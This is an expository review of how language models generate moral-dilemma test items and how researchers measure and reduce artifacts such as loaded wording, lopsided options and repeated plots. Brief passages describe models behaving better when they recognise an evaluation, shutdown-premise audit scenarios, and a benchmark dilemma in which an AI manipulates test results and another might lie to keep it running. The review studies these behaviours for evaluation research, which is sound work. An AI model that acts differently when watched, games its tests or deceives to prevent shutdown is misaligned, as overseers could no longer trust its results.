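# Reducing artifacts in machine-written moral scenarios: which generation methods restore difficulty and realism, and at what cost

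## What are artifacts in machine-written moral scenarios, and where do they enter?

A moral scenario is a short description of a situation in which someone has to decide what to do, usually ending with a question or a set of options. Psychologists and philosophers have long used them to study people. Researchers now also use them to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people bring these systems their moral problems and companies let them act with little supervision. A test can need hundreds or thousands of scenarios, and researchers often have a language model, called a generator, write them.

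An artifact is a pattern in scenarios that comes from how they were written, not from the moral situations they describe, and that changes test results. For example, if the better of two options were nearly always the longer one, a model could score well by picking the longer option, and its score would be weak evidence of its moral judgment. Length would then be a surface cue, which is a feature of wording, length or format that lets a reader predict the answer without understanding the situation.

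### Where test scenarios come from

Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 datasets in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* and found four sources of material. They separate the scenario from its label (the judgment attached to it) because a dataset can take the two from different sources.

Moral scenarios come from web posts, scholars, lay people or machine generation. Web posts, mostly from Reddit, are cheap to collect and naturally worded, but they overrepresent young men in North America. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, together with people's judgments on them. Scholars write scenarios themselves or borrow questionnaires and vignettes from psychology, which gives them control over topic and structure. However, psychologists designed most of these instruments to measure humans.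 Lay people, often paid crowdworkers, write and judge scenarios in large numbers.

Most of the 45 datasets go back to the same three older ones (ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101), which draw mainly on Reddit and crowdwork. Relatively few evaluations use real cases, even though Reddit is a popular source. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of models and found artificial dilemmas in 37, staged everyday scenarios in 24 and cases from real-world sources in 14.

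Researchers have several reasons to generate test questions with language models. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, argue that existing moral questionnaires are too short, and that models may have seen both the questions and the published results in training. Generation can also broaden coverage. For *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), researchers crossed 23 kinds of dilemma with 10 relationships and had GPT 4.1 Mini write three queries for each pair, 690 in total. Generation can save money too, as Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) found in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, where they produced reading-comprehension questions for a fraction of what the original crowdwork had cost. However, Clausen and colleagues raise the objection that it is circular to test language models on data from language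 models.

Outside moral dilemmas, Perez and colleagues published 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 2022 on traits such as power-seeking, about two thirds of them written by models. A 2024 re-analysis, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, found hints in the answer choices and differences in format. One model gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. A newer generator closed most of the average gap once it received topics from the human-written questions, so these figures describe the generators of 2022 more than generators in general.

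### A scenario from a bare prompt

Suppose a researcher asks a model for "a realistic moral dilemma in which an employee finds that a colleague has falsified an expense claim, with two options", and adds nothing else. An invented but typical result:

> Emma is a dedicated accountant who discovers that her colleague and close friend, Mark, has dishonestly falsified an expense claim to steal $400 from their company. Emma is torn between her loyalty to Mark and her duty to be honest. What should Emma do?
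>
> (A) Do the right thing and report the false claim to their manager.
>
> (B) Betray the company's trust and help Mark cover up his theft.

| Kind of artifact | What it is | In the Emma scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | Words that already carry the moral verdict | "dishonestly", "steal", "betray" |
| Missing detail | The text omits the clutter of real life, and with it facts that a person would weigh | Nothing on how Emma found out, what Mark says about it, or what the company usually does |
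| Lopsided options | One option looks so much better that nobody needs to read the situation | "Do the right thing" against "Betray the company's trust" |
| Stock plot | The same story recurs across many items | A conscientious employee discovers wrongdoing by someone close to her |
| Repeated style | The same names, phrases and sentence patterns recur | "Emma", "is torn between", "What should Emma do?" |

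A reader can spot the first three in a single item but needs a set of items to spot the last two, because an accountant called Emma is a problem only when she recurs.

### The basic pipeline

Most projects turn a request like this into a dataset in five steps: instruction, draft, automatic check, label, and release. Each step can introduce an artifact or help preserve an existing one.

The instruction states the topic, the format and the rules. Scenarios often lack detail because researchers tell the generator to leave it out. A prompt in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) calls for a "concise, realistic moral dilemma" and, a few lines later, for generic names and places. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, capped their scenarios at 100 words. There are good reasons for such rules, such as avoiding cultural references,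 but they leave little room for specific details, like facts about a particular office.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, give some evidence that the loss matters. They list ways a vignette writer signals what is morally relevant: leaving out incidental details such as the weather and the furniture, using words like "steal" or "lie", framing the case as an explicit dilemma, and relying on the convention that whatever a text mentions must matter. In their first experiment, human raters compared answers from six models with answers from lay people on 12 published vignettes, and four of the models were better than the lay people at identifying the morally relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new vignettes with irrelevant details and without loaded language. No model was better than the lay people at this, and three were worse. The new vignettes were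 also unpublished, so the models could not have seen them in training, which could explain the weaker results instead of, or as well as, the change in detail.

Instructions also fix the structure of a dilemma. The template in *Right vs. Right* (2024) requires two actions, each with one good and one bad consequence. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) asked for a sentence of background, a sentence of conflict and a short question about one action. These formats make the items easy to score but leave out other things a person might do, such as Emma asking Mark to withdraw the claim. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people chose a compromise or a reframed alternative about 60% of the time when both were added to two-option dilemmas.

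Loaded wording, stock plots and lopsided options mostly enter in the draft, when the generator writes the situation and the options. Galatolo and colleagues asked for "a diverse set" of scenarios and supplied examples. In three of the scenarios they print, Clara finds out that her father runs a financial scam, Alice uncovers corruption that implicates her family's business, and Emma discovers that her employer sells a harmful product. In all three, a woman learns of wrongdoing close to her and must choose between exposing it and protecting people she is tied to.

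A few examples can't show how common artifacts are, and the available counts come from fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) covers about 20,000 model-written stories, of which 51% contain a lighthouse and 26.5% a character called Elias. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories and found the models' stories consistently more alike. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not fix this, and neither did telling the model what to avoid. The method in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) removed 95% of the concentration on favourite names, but the plots still converged. Moral scenarios are shorter and more constrained than stories, so the percentages will not carry over, but the repetition probably will.

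MoralChoice, a dataset that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, contains a clear example of lopsided options. For its 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, they told GPT-4 to write two actions such that anyone with common sense would choose the first. In one, a surgeon in a high-risk operation can follow procedures to save the patient or "make a critical mistake". The answer is obvious by design, because the team wanted clear cases. The scenario is still flawed, because readers can pick the answer from the options alone, without knowing about the operation, and because nobody chooses to make a mistake.

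The imbalance can be subtler than that. In Choi and colleagues' study, people picked the added alternatives at nearly the same rate whether a human or GPT-5 had written them (60% and 62%). Fifteen language models picked the human-written alternatives 41% of the time and GPT-5's 82% of the time. The two groups of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not be the cause. If it is, something in the writing affects models' choices but has little effect on people's.

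The next step is an automatic check, in which a program removes near-duplicates or a model grades the drafts. Jotautaitė and colleagues had GPT-4o write more than 2,500 dilemmas and then grade them on 20 questions. They kept 1,079, a yield of at most 43% (yield is the share of drafts that survive a step). A manual check of one tenth of the dilemmas agreed with GPT-4o's grades in over 92% of cases, but the team warns that using a single model to write and grade may introduce its own biases. This would probably lead to repeated style, because a model that grades its own style higher will pass more of it. Filters for similar wording can also miss repeated plots, as in the dilemmas about Clara's father and Emma's employer, which share a plot but hardly any words.

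At the label step, people or models attach a judgment to each scenario. Scherrer and colleagues hired annotators to mark which moral rules each action breaks, and settled differences by majority vote. Labelling adds no text, but it can select for scenarios with lopsided options. Annotators will agree at once about the surgeon scenario, so a team that treats agreement as a sign of quality will keep it and discard the cases that made people hesitate.

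Release is the last step, and it lets artifacts spread through reuse. In August 2026 *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* still used 1,367 MoralChoice scenarios, including the one about the surgeon. Published items can also enter the training data of later models or serve as seed cases, the real or human-written material that a generator receives as a starting point. Reuse can also happen within a single project. For *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the scenarios, three experts approved 91 of them, and those 91 were used as seeds for the rest of a set of about 225. Expert review protects the seeds against obvious errors, but any habit of phrasing that the experts did not notice can still pass to the other scenarios.

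### Validity, difficulty and realism

People who call a scenario "good" may mean that it is valid, difficult, or realistic. Validity is whether the scenario meets its specification, such as containing a real moral conflict. Difficulty is how often models answer incorrectly when the scenario has a defensible reference answer, or how far their answers are from the spread of human answers when it doesn't. Realism is how closely the scenario resembles situations that people or deployed systems encounter.

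The Emma scenario is valid because loyalty and honesty conflict in it, but it is hardly difficult. Gill and colleagues measured the same combination in reading comprehension by having GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two demanding datasets. Language researchers generally preferred its edits of the test passages and questions to human edits because its edits followed the guidelines better, but the generated versions were easier for models. The size of that gap may differ for moral scenarios, but the finding shows that a validity check can pass items that have lost their difficulty.

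Other versions of the expense claim also show that validity, difficulty and realism can occur separately. In one, Emma notices a taxi fare on a day when Mark worked from home, asks him about it, and he corrects the date. Such errors are common in offices, but this one involves no moral conflict, so as a dilemma it is realistic but invalid. In another, the text says only that something about Mark's claim bothers Emma and asks whether she should act. Models will often miss the answer in the key, but only because the text omits the facts, so the item is difficult but invalid. In a third, reporting Mark's $400 triggers an audit that closes a children's hospital, while silence allows a second fraud that ruins two hundred pensioners. The conflict is real and may well be hard, but the scenario is unrealistic because accountants don't face such choices.

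Invalid items do reach published datasets. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reviewed dilemmas from DailyDilemmas by hand and removed the unclear ones, including one about donating flowers to a hospital. Realism is harder to check by eye, and extra detail does not guarantee it. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o revise their twelve new vignettes. Several of these describe the weather, and both hospital scenes mention white walls. Such details can themselves become a repeated style.

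Difficulty needs the most care. Snoswell and colleagues point out that reasonable people can disagree on moral matters, so often no single answer is correct, yet 52 of the 69 papers they reviewed score models against a reference standard. In arithmetic, a harder item is one that more models get wrong. This measure works for a moral item only if its reference answer is defensible. If Emma has to countersign the claim and she knows it is false, few people would defend her signing, so a model that tells her to sign has failed.

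Informed people may well disagree about whether Emma should go to the manager at once or first give Mark a day to withdraw the claim. That would make it a contested item, and a model can then be wrong only about the human split, the shares of judges who choose each answer. If 60 people in 100 would give Mark the day and a model recommends it 95 times in 100, the model's usual answer matches the majority's but its answers understate the disagreement. A split alone does not make an item contested. People would also divide over the version in which something merely bothers Emma, because each of them would imagine a different claim, and one more sentence of fact might end that disagreement. The disagreement over giving Mark a day would remain because it is about what Emma owes a friend, which no fact about the taxi fare will settle.

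## How can we tell whether a pipeline has reduced them?

Researchers need to check both the text of the scenarios and the test results for artifacts. A pattern in the text may not affect any score, and scores can change for reasons unrelated to artifacts, such as a new pipeline step that makes scenarios harder only by making them confusing.

### Cues in the text

A partial-input test hides part of an item and checks whether a model can still predict the answer. For the Emma scenario, the model would see the two loaded options without the story and would still choose easily. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so a score well above that across a dataset suggests that the options alone reveal the answers.

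Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran this test on popular benchmarks in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then scored it on questions it had not seen. On MMLU, a benchmark that draws on human exams, guessing gives 25% and the trained model got 39%. On a replica of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options, it got 61%.

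Such a score is only a lower bound, because another classifier might find cues that this one missed. Prompting a model instead of training it finds even fewer cues. On a ten-option version of MMLU, the same small model got 23% when prompted and 41% after training. If a team only prompts a model with the options, a score near chance therefore doesn't show that the items are free of cues. Individual models also give noisy results, so *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, takes the majority vote of three.

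A high score is ambiguous too. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that some models succeed by inferring the missing question and answering it, which takes skill. This could easily happen with moral items, since anyone who reads "report the false claim" and "give Mark a day to withdraw it" can reconstruct most of the story. It therefore helps to run the same test on human-written items in the same format and compare the two scores with each other rather than with chance.

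Another approach is to train a classifier to separate machine-written scenarios from human-written ones. If it does no better than chance on new scenarios, the machine-written ones have no remaining patterns that this classifier can detect. If it does well, the cause may be something harmless, such as spelling. *SHELF* (2026) shows that a measurable pattern can matter little for some purposes. It is a collection of about 63,000 machine-written documents for testing library cataloguing, and 19.1% of them name their own subject class in the first 200 words, against 6.1% of comparable human-written book passages. Deleting the words that matched a document's labels lowered the average score of 21 models by 3.4 points, while deleting as many random words had almost no effect. The cue inflated scores, but the order of the models hardly changed.

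The opposite error is also possible, where the style looks human but a deeper pattern remains. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 maths problems and had language models write another 224 while posing as students. Experts and four models graded both sets, and all four models' grades were closer to the experts' on the machine-written answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean squared error was 1.24 on those and 2.96 on the students' answers. Changing the surface style did not close the gap, and the machines' mistakes resembled one another more than the students' did. The equivalent in moral scenarios would be a stock plot in new wording. However, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found the reverse gap for essays, with model graders making larger errors on machine-written essays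 than on human ones.

### Realism

The obvious way to measure realism is to ask people to rate it. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 participants rated 100 scenarios that test how AI systems behave. Each scenario had five raters, and the mean score was 4.10 out of 5. But that mean combines five scales, including how clear the user's intent is and whether the scenario tests what it should. Real situations are often unclear, so a scenario can score higher on clarity by being less realistic. A score like 4.10 is also easier to interpret if the same people have rated real cases.

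*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) scores content realism and stylistic realism separately. The distinction is useful because a moral scenario can lack one and not the other. An expense claim that leads to the closure of a children's hospital is unrealistic in content, however natural the wording. The Emma scenario describes a fairly common event in words few people would use.

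Model raters are cheaper than people but may favour machine-written text. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two model judges ranked machine-written maths and physics problems above problems from a demanding, human-curated set. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), model judges scored machine-written questions slightly above real SAT questions, possibly because they favour that style. A good rating from a model is therefore weak evidence that a pipeline has restored realism or difficulty.

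The model under test may also write in its reasoning that a scenario looks like an evaluation. This matters because a model may behave better when it treats a scenario as a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often this recognition occurs, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

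Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore also ask models directly which of two records of an AI system at work is more likely to come from an evaluation (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) turns this comparison into a score called the realism win rate. A judge model sees pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and the win rate is the share of pairs in which it mistakes the test for the real one. A rate of 50% would mean the judge can't tell them apart.

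Pairwise comparisons work better than single ratings here because judges can also mistake real material for tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did with high confidence for real coding sessions. But the result depends heavily on which real transcripts are used. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, the model judged those with harmful requests less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A moral dilemma would probably have the same disadvantage against everyday chats, so the fair comparison is with real dilemmas, such as posts on an advice forum. For this reason, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes ten real sessions with misbehaviour in its comparison set of 30.

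A scenario's premise can matter more than its details. In coding tests, giving the model that simulates the test real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the tested model learns that it will be shut down, the rate stayed near zero even with these materials. Rewriting the premise raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports a similar limit. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but the harmful premise and the structure of the story still made the session as a whole recognizable as a test.

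Making a scenario more realistic can also make it less valid. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a simulated session, and the simulator then revised the step to look more like real use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, but with GPT-5.5 the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In a moral scenario, the equivalent would be a more lifelike version of the Emma scenario in which nobody has falsified anything. Model judges produced both scores, and the team did not check either against human judgment. These studies also concern long simulated sessions, mostly with AI agents, so their figures may not hold for a 100-word dilemma.

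### Errors, human splits and rankings

For items with a defensible reference answer, the error rate measures difficulty, but broken items raise it too. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models design test sets in four fields, including reasoning about other people's beliefs. Automatic checks removed about 11% of the 16,669 items. The models that wrote more broken items also wrote items with lower discrimination, which means that success on an item was less closely tied to success on the rest of the set. Discrimination helps interpret the error rate, because an item that strong models miss as often as weak ones may well have a wrong answer key or unclear text.

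For contested items, the measure is how far the model's answers are from the human split. With two options, the simplest version is the difference between the share of people who choose an option and the share of the model's answers that choose it across many runs. If 60% of people and 95% of the model's answers favour giving Mark a day, the difference is 35 points. With more options, researchers can add up the absolute differences for all options and halve the total.

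Measuring how people split on a dilemma takes many judges. If 60% of people would choose one option, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five judges and still 5 points with 100. Choi and colleagues collected five judgments per dilemma and took the most common choice as the human answer. Five judgments are reasonable for that purpose, but they are too few to measure a split.

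A small gap between model and human judgments can also mislead. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models matched human judgments on 30 moral scenarios that were in or close to their training data, but diverged when the researchers changed the wording slightly. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of prisoners who were rightfully convicted than for those who were wrongfully convicted, while most models rated the two about the same. Models and people can also give different reasons for the same verdict. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned when explaining their judgments, compared with 35.2% for people.

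Researchers who care more about which model is better than about the scores themselves can check whether the models rank in the same order on the new items as on trusted ones. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. *EvalBuilder* (2026) notes that a benchmark can preserve the order while shifting or compressing all the scores.

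Different measures of the same pipeline can disagree, as they do for the machine-written replica of MMLU made with *YourBench* (2025), a tool that writes test questions from documents. When scores were averaged over seven subjects, eight models ranked in the same order on the replica as on the original, a correlation of 1. The replica's questions were harder, but they also contained more surface cues, and a trained model got 61% from the options alone. The ranking did not reveal this problem. The correlation was also only 0.30 across the 56 separate pairs of a model and a subject, so the perfect correlation for the averages is weak evidence about any one subject.

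Rankings based on a few models are unstable. *SHELF* compared the order of models on two of its own tasks, and the correlation was 0.45 after the first nine models and 0.815 after all 24. The choice of models also matters, because almost any test will put models in roughly the right order if they range from very weak to very strong.

### A controlled comparison in reading comprehension

Gill and colleagues made the cleanest comparison so far of machine-written and human-written test items, using two datasets of questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as how much more one painting sold for than another. Many items come with small edits to the passage or question, most of them meant to change the answer. A model that relies on cues will tend to miss the change.

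The team gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from the same datasets and asked for new questions and edits. Instructions meant for crowdworkers worked poorly as prompts, and only a quarter of the 16 CondaQA questions in a trial were valid. The team then broke the task into smaller steps, generated eight questions for each passage and kept the first one that passed a series of automatic checks. One team member judged 72.8% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the resulting DROP questions to be valid.

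Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students judged whether machine-written or human-written items better met the specification. On CondaQA questions, they preferred the machine's version in 35.5% of cases and the human one in 32.3%. When the comparison was limited to machine questions that both the annotator and a team member considered valid, those figures were 53.3% and 20.0%. But on DROP questions with an added reasoning step, annotators preferred the human version in 34.4% of cases and the machine's in 18.8%.

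To test difficulty, the team used only valid machine-written questions, collected answers from three people on each, and dropped any question on which no two people agreed. Five models then answered the remaining questions and human-written questions from the same datasets. DROP scores measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, machine-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, machine-written |
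|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The machine-written items were valid, and annotators often preferred them, but they were easier for every model except Llama-3.3-70B on CondaQA, whose score barely changed. On a stricter measure, which credits a model only if it answers a question correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions, Llama fell from 51.2% to 36.4%, while the three OpenAI models gained between 6 and 10.5 points. Self-bias may explain part of those gains, since an OpenAI model wrote the items. On DROP, Llama gained as much as the others.

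The order of the models changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o went from last to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.3. On DROP the order stayed the same.

Chance could explain much of the new CondaQA ranking because the samples are small. The machine-written CondaQA set has 59 questions on unedited passages, so each question is worth 1.7 points, and the top four models are within 4.4 points of each other. Even GPT-4o's 14-point rise is less than two standard errors by a rough calculation.

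The DROP gap is larger, but some of it may come from how the human-written questions were selected rather than from who wrote them. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written questions in this comparison but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 from the same dataset, close to its 84.8 on the machine-written ones. The human-written questions in the comparison were unusually hard, and the team could not fully explain why. DROP's original writers also had to produce questions that an older model could not answer, a simple form of adversarial filtering, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. CondaQA showed no such discrepancy between samples, so its smaller gap is probably more reliable.

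Gill and colleagues suggest that the machine-written questions may follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. The machine-written CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words against 27 for the human-written ones. The team leaves open whether its own method contributed to these differences. Dividing the task into steps and checking each one made more questions valid but may also have made them simpler. Comparing valid questions that passed the filters with valid questions that failed them would help show whether it did.

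### Newer generators and moral items

No one appears to have repeated this experiment with a generator from 2026. *SHELF* comes closest in date, with documents that models wrote in late 2025 and August 2026. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88 out of 1 at identifying the subjects of these documents and 0.51 on human-written book passages. The two sets differ in topic and form, so authorship is only one possible cause of the gap. The rankings of 24 models were similar on both sets, with a correlation of 0.87, although the uncertainty runs from 0.61 to 0.98. These results suggest that newer machine-written text can still be much easier than human-written text, and that model rankings can stay largely the same despite the difference.

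Exams show whether machine-written items are also easier for people, and the results are mixed. Test-takers in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found machine-written questions easier than human-written ones. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* found no significant difference across 24 pairs matched by topic, but a person had screened the machine's questions first. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students took a test with both kinds, and the machine's questions separated strong students from weak ones less well. A systematic review, *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, found no significant difference of this kind but rated the certainty of the evidence as very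 low.

No comparison on moral items appears to be as well controlled as the one in reading comprehension. The closest is by Choi and colleagues, who found that models, unlike people, strongly favoured GPT-5's alternatives over human-written ones. The difference was almost as large for other companies' models as for GPT-5 itself (about 41 and 45 points), so a model's preference for its own writing can't explain most of it. But the two kinds of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, and choosing a compromise is not an error, so the study can't show that machine-written items are easier. Kilov and colleagues found weaker results on their new vignettes, but these have more than one possible cause. It is plausible that machine-written moral scenarios are too easy, but the best evidence for this comes from other tasks.

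### The missing experiment

To test a pipeline step cleanly, a team would start with seed cases that already have labels, either a defensible reference answer or a record of how people's judgments split. The team would turn each seed into two scenarios with the same generator, instructions and length limit, varying only the step under test. If that step were human rewriting, an editor would revise one scenario in each pair and leave the other alone. A person would also write a third version from the same seed, to show how much room for improvement there is.

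People and several models would then judge all the versions. Each person should see only one version of each seed, because reading the other could influence their answer. Both versions need new human judgments even though they start with the same label, because an edit can accidentally change the moral situation. If an editor replaces "falsified an expense claim" with "put the wrong date on an expense claim", Mark may no longer have done anything wrong.

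These human judgments help separate artifacts from real changes. If neutral wording for Emma's two options makes models less likely to recommend reporting Mark but leaves people's answers the same, the old wording was probably a cue that mainly affected models. If people's answers change too, either the old wording had also influenced people or the edit changed what is at stake, and someone has to read the items to find out which.

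The experiment would have to be larger than the one on CondaQA. If a model's answer changes between right and wrong on 30% of the seeds, the team would need about 230 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy. To test rankings, the team would also need about two dozen models, including many of similar ability.

Filtering needs a slightly different test, because a filter deletes scenarios instead of rewriting them. The team would remove invalid items from both the filtered set and a random sample of the original drafts, then compare the two. If the filtered scenarios are harder for models that were not used for filtering, but no harder for people, the filter has probably removed cues and not just kept the confusing items.

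## Does starting from real cases help?

A generator that receives only an instruction tends to produce stock plots. Many teams therefore give it a seed case, so that people supply the situation and the model only writes it up. There is little evidence that this makes scenarios more realistic, though it ought to. No study appears to have compared the same generator's output with and without real seeds, and several datasets that start from human material keep very little of it.

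### How much of the case survives

Suppose Emma had written about the expense claim on an advice forum. This post is invented, but the style is typical:

> I do the expenses for a small firm (nine of us). Mark, who got me this job, put in $412 for a client dinner on the 14th. On the 14th he was at his daughter's school concert. I know because I was sitting behind him. When I brought it up he said they never paid him back for fixing the van in spring, so it evens out, which is sort of true? They did mess him around over that. He wants it signed off by Friday because our boss is back Monday and she "asks questions". My husband says it's not my money. Would I be wrong to just hand it back to him and not tell anyone?

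The bare prompt produced a scenario in which Emma "is torn between" loyalty and honesty. In this version, nobody names a value, Mark has a partly fair excuse, and Emma proposes something other than reporting him or covering for him. Readers have to work out for themselves whether her husband's opinion matters.

A researcher can pass on anything from the theme of this post to every word of it.

| Strength of seeding | What the generator receives | What happens to the expense claim |
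|---|---|---|
| Topic or norm | "Reporting a friend who cheats on expenses" | The generator invents the people, facts and options, and may well produce the dedicated accountant again |
| Case summarised and expanded | "A bookkeeper learns that a friend has claimed for a dinner that never happened. He says the firm owes him money." | The debt survives, but the concert, the husband and the deadline are gone, and the generator fills the gaps |
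| Post lightly edited | The whole post, with an instruction to change one or two details | Mark becomes Dan and the concert becomes a football match |
| Post used as it stands | Nothing, because the researcher needs no generator | Everything stays, including Emma's one-sided view |

Weak seeding requires little source material because one theme can yield dozens of scenarios, while each lightly edited or unedited scenario requires its own suitable post.

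### Norms and questions as seeds

*DailyDilemmas* starts from short descriptions of actions in Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social norms. One is "When you don't like a certain food, eating it." GPT-4 turned this into a dinner where a friend has worked hard on a dish the guest dislikes. It then wrote an 80-word story about what could go wrong with each choice, and listed the people affected and the values behind their decisions.

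The team generated more than 50,000 dilemmas this way. They dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and sampled 80 from each, for a total of 1,360. Equal sampling keeps one topic from dominating, but it can't add conflicts that GPT-4 never wrote. When the team grouped the values by Aristotle's virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half and courage, the next most common, for 22%. They attributed such imbalances to bias in GPT-4. Dropping the rare values probably made the set even less varied.

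A single norm also provides only one theme, while real dilemmas tend to mix several. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites an analysis of 100,000 everyday dilemmas in which people saw most dilemmas as combining two topics. Emma's post, for example, is about both money at work and what she owes the man who got her the job.

*DailyDilemmas* compared its dataset with real life using 30 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model found the three dilemmas in the dataset closest to each post. Its annotators judged half of these 90 matches to be similar to the post, with only moderate agreement between them.

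These matches are reasonable evidence that the dataset covers subjects people post about, but weak evidence of realism, because the team looked only at the closest matches and would have missed any dilemma unlike a real post. Some of the overlap may also come from the seeds, since Social Chemistry draws on Reddit. In a second check, about 60% of the values in the matched dilemmas also appeared in the comments under five posts, but the team had chosen the posts because they matched well.

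Some scenarios, such as those about what advanced AI systems might do, have no stock of real cases to draw on. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started instead from 1,040 short yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI would lie about another AI's intentions to keep it from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten dilemmas for each question, in settings such as healthcare and education, and the team sampled 3,000 of them to form AIRiskDilemmas.

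The question about lying became a story in which an AI has manipulated its test results while developing treatments for incurable diseases, and shutting it down would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. The story is new but keeps the seed's loaded wording, ending with the question of whether the model under test would "obscure the truth about the AI's deceptive behavior". Two annotators rated 150 of the dilemmas, but only on how well the listed values supported each action (4.25 out of 5), not on realism.

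### Asking for the voice of a real post

Another approach is to tell the generator to write the way people write online. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, did this for DAISY, a set of 4,941 requests for advice. They began with 1,194 scenarios from six existing datasets, including posts from an advice forum, datasets on political opinions, and AIRiskDilemmas. GPT-4o rewrote each scenario several times, giving each version a different motive, such as fear of failure or care for someone close.

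GPT-4o was prompted to write something a person "would actually post on Reddit or send to a friend", in at most 150 tokens (roughly 110 words) and without naming values such as honesty or loyalty. The ban on naming values is a sensible defence against loaded wording.

The casual voice is a less convincing way to add realism. In an example from the prompt, an AI's forecast of a failed corn crop becomes a message from someone whose neighbours may lose their harvest, ending "should i warn stores even if it crashes prices?" The lower-case spelling is realistic, but the situation is not, because few people are ever in a position to crash the price of corn. Thousands of messages written to the same instructions may also develop their own repeated style, with "hey" replacing "is torn between".

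The length limit also forces GPT-4o to drop details. Emma's post has about 120 words, and GPT-4o could easily cut the husband or the van repair, though without the repair Mark is simply a thief.

Two annotators audited 202 of the rewrites, assessing among other things whether a person could realistically encounter the situation. Rakshit and colleagues report that the annotators agreed fairly well on this (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the kappa does not measure how many rewrites passed. The first round of rewriting also favored care and safety so heavily that the team ran a second round for the neglected motives. Even then, 950 of the messages were about care for someone close and 222 were about tradition.

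Rewriting existing datasets also makes it hard to tell where a scenario came from. An item that reached DAISY through AIRiskDilemmas began as a one-line question. Claude turned the question into a story, and GPT-4o then turned the story into a forum-style message. No stage involved a real case. Each base scenario yields about four messages on average, so the 4,941 items contain far fewer separate situations.

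### MoReBench: different seeds, same models

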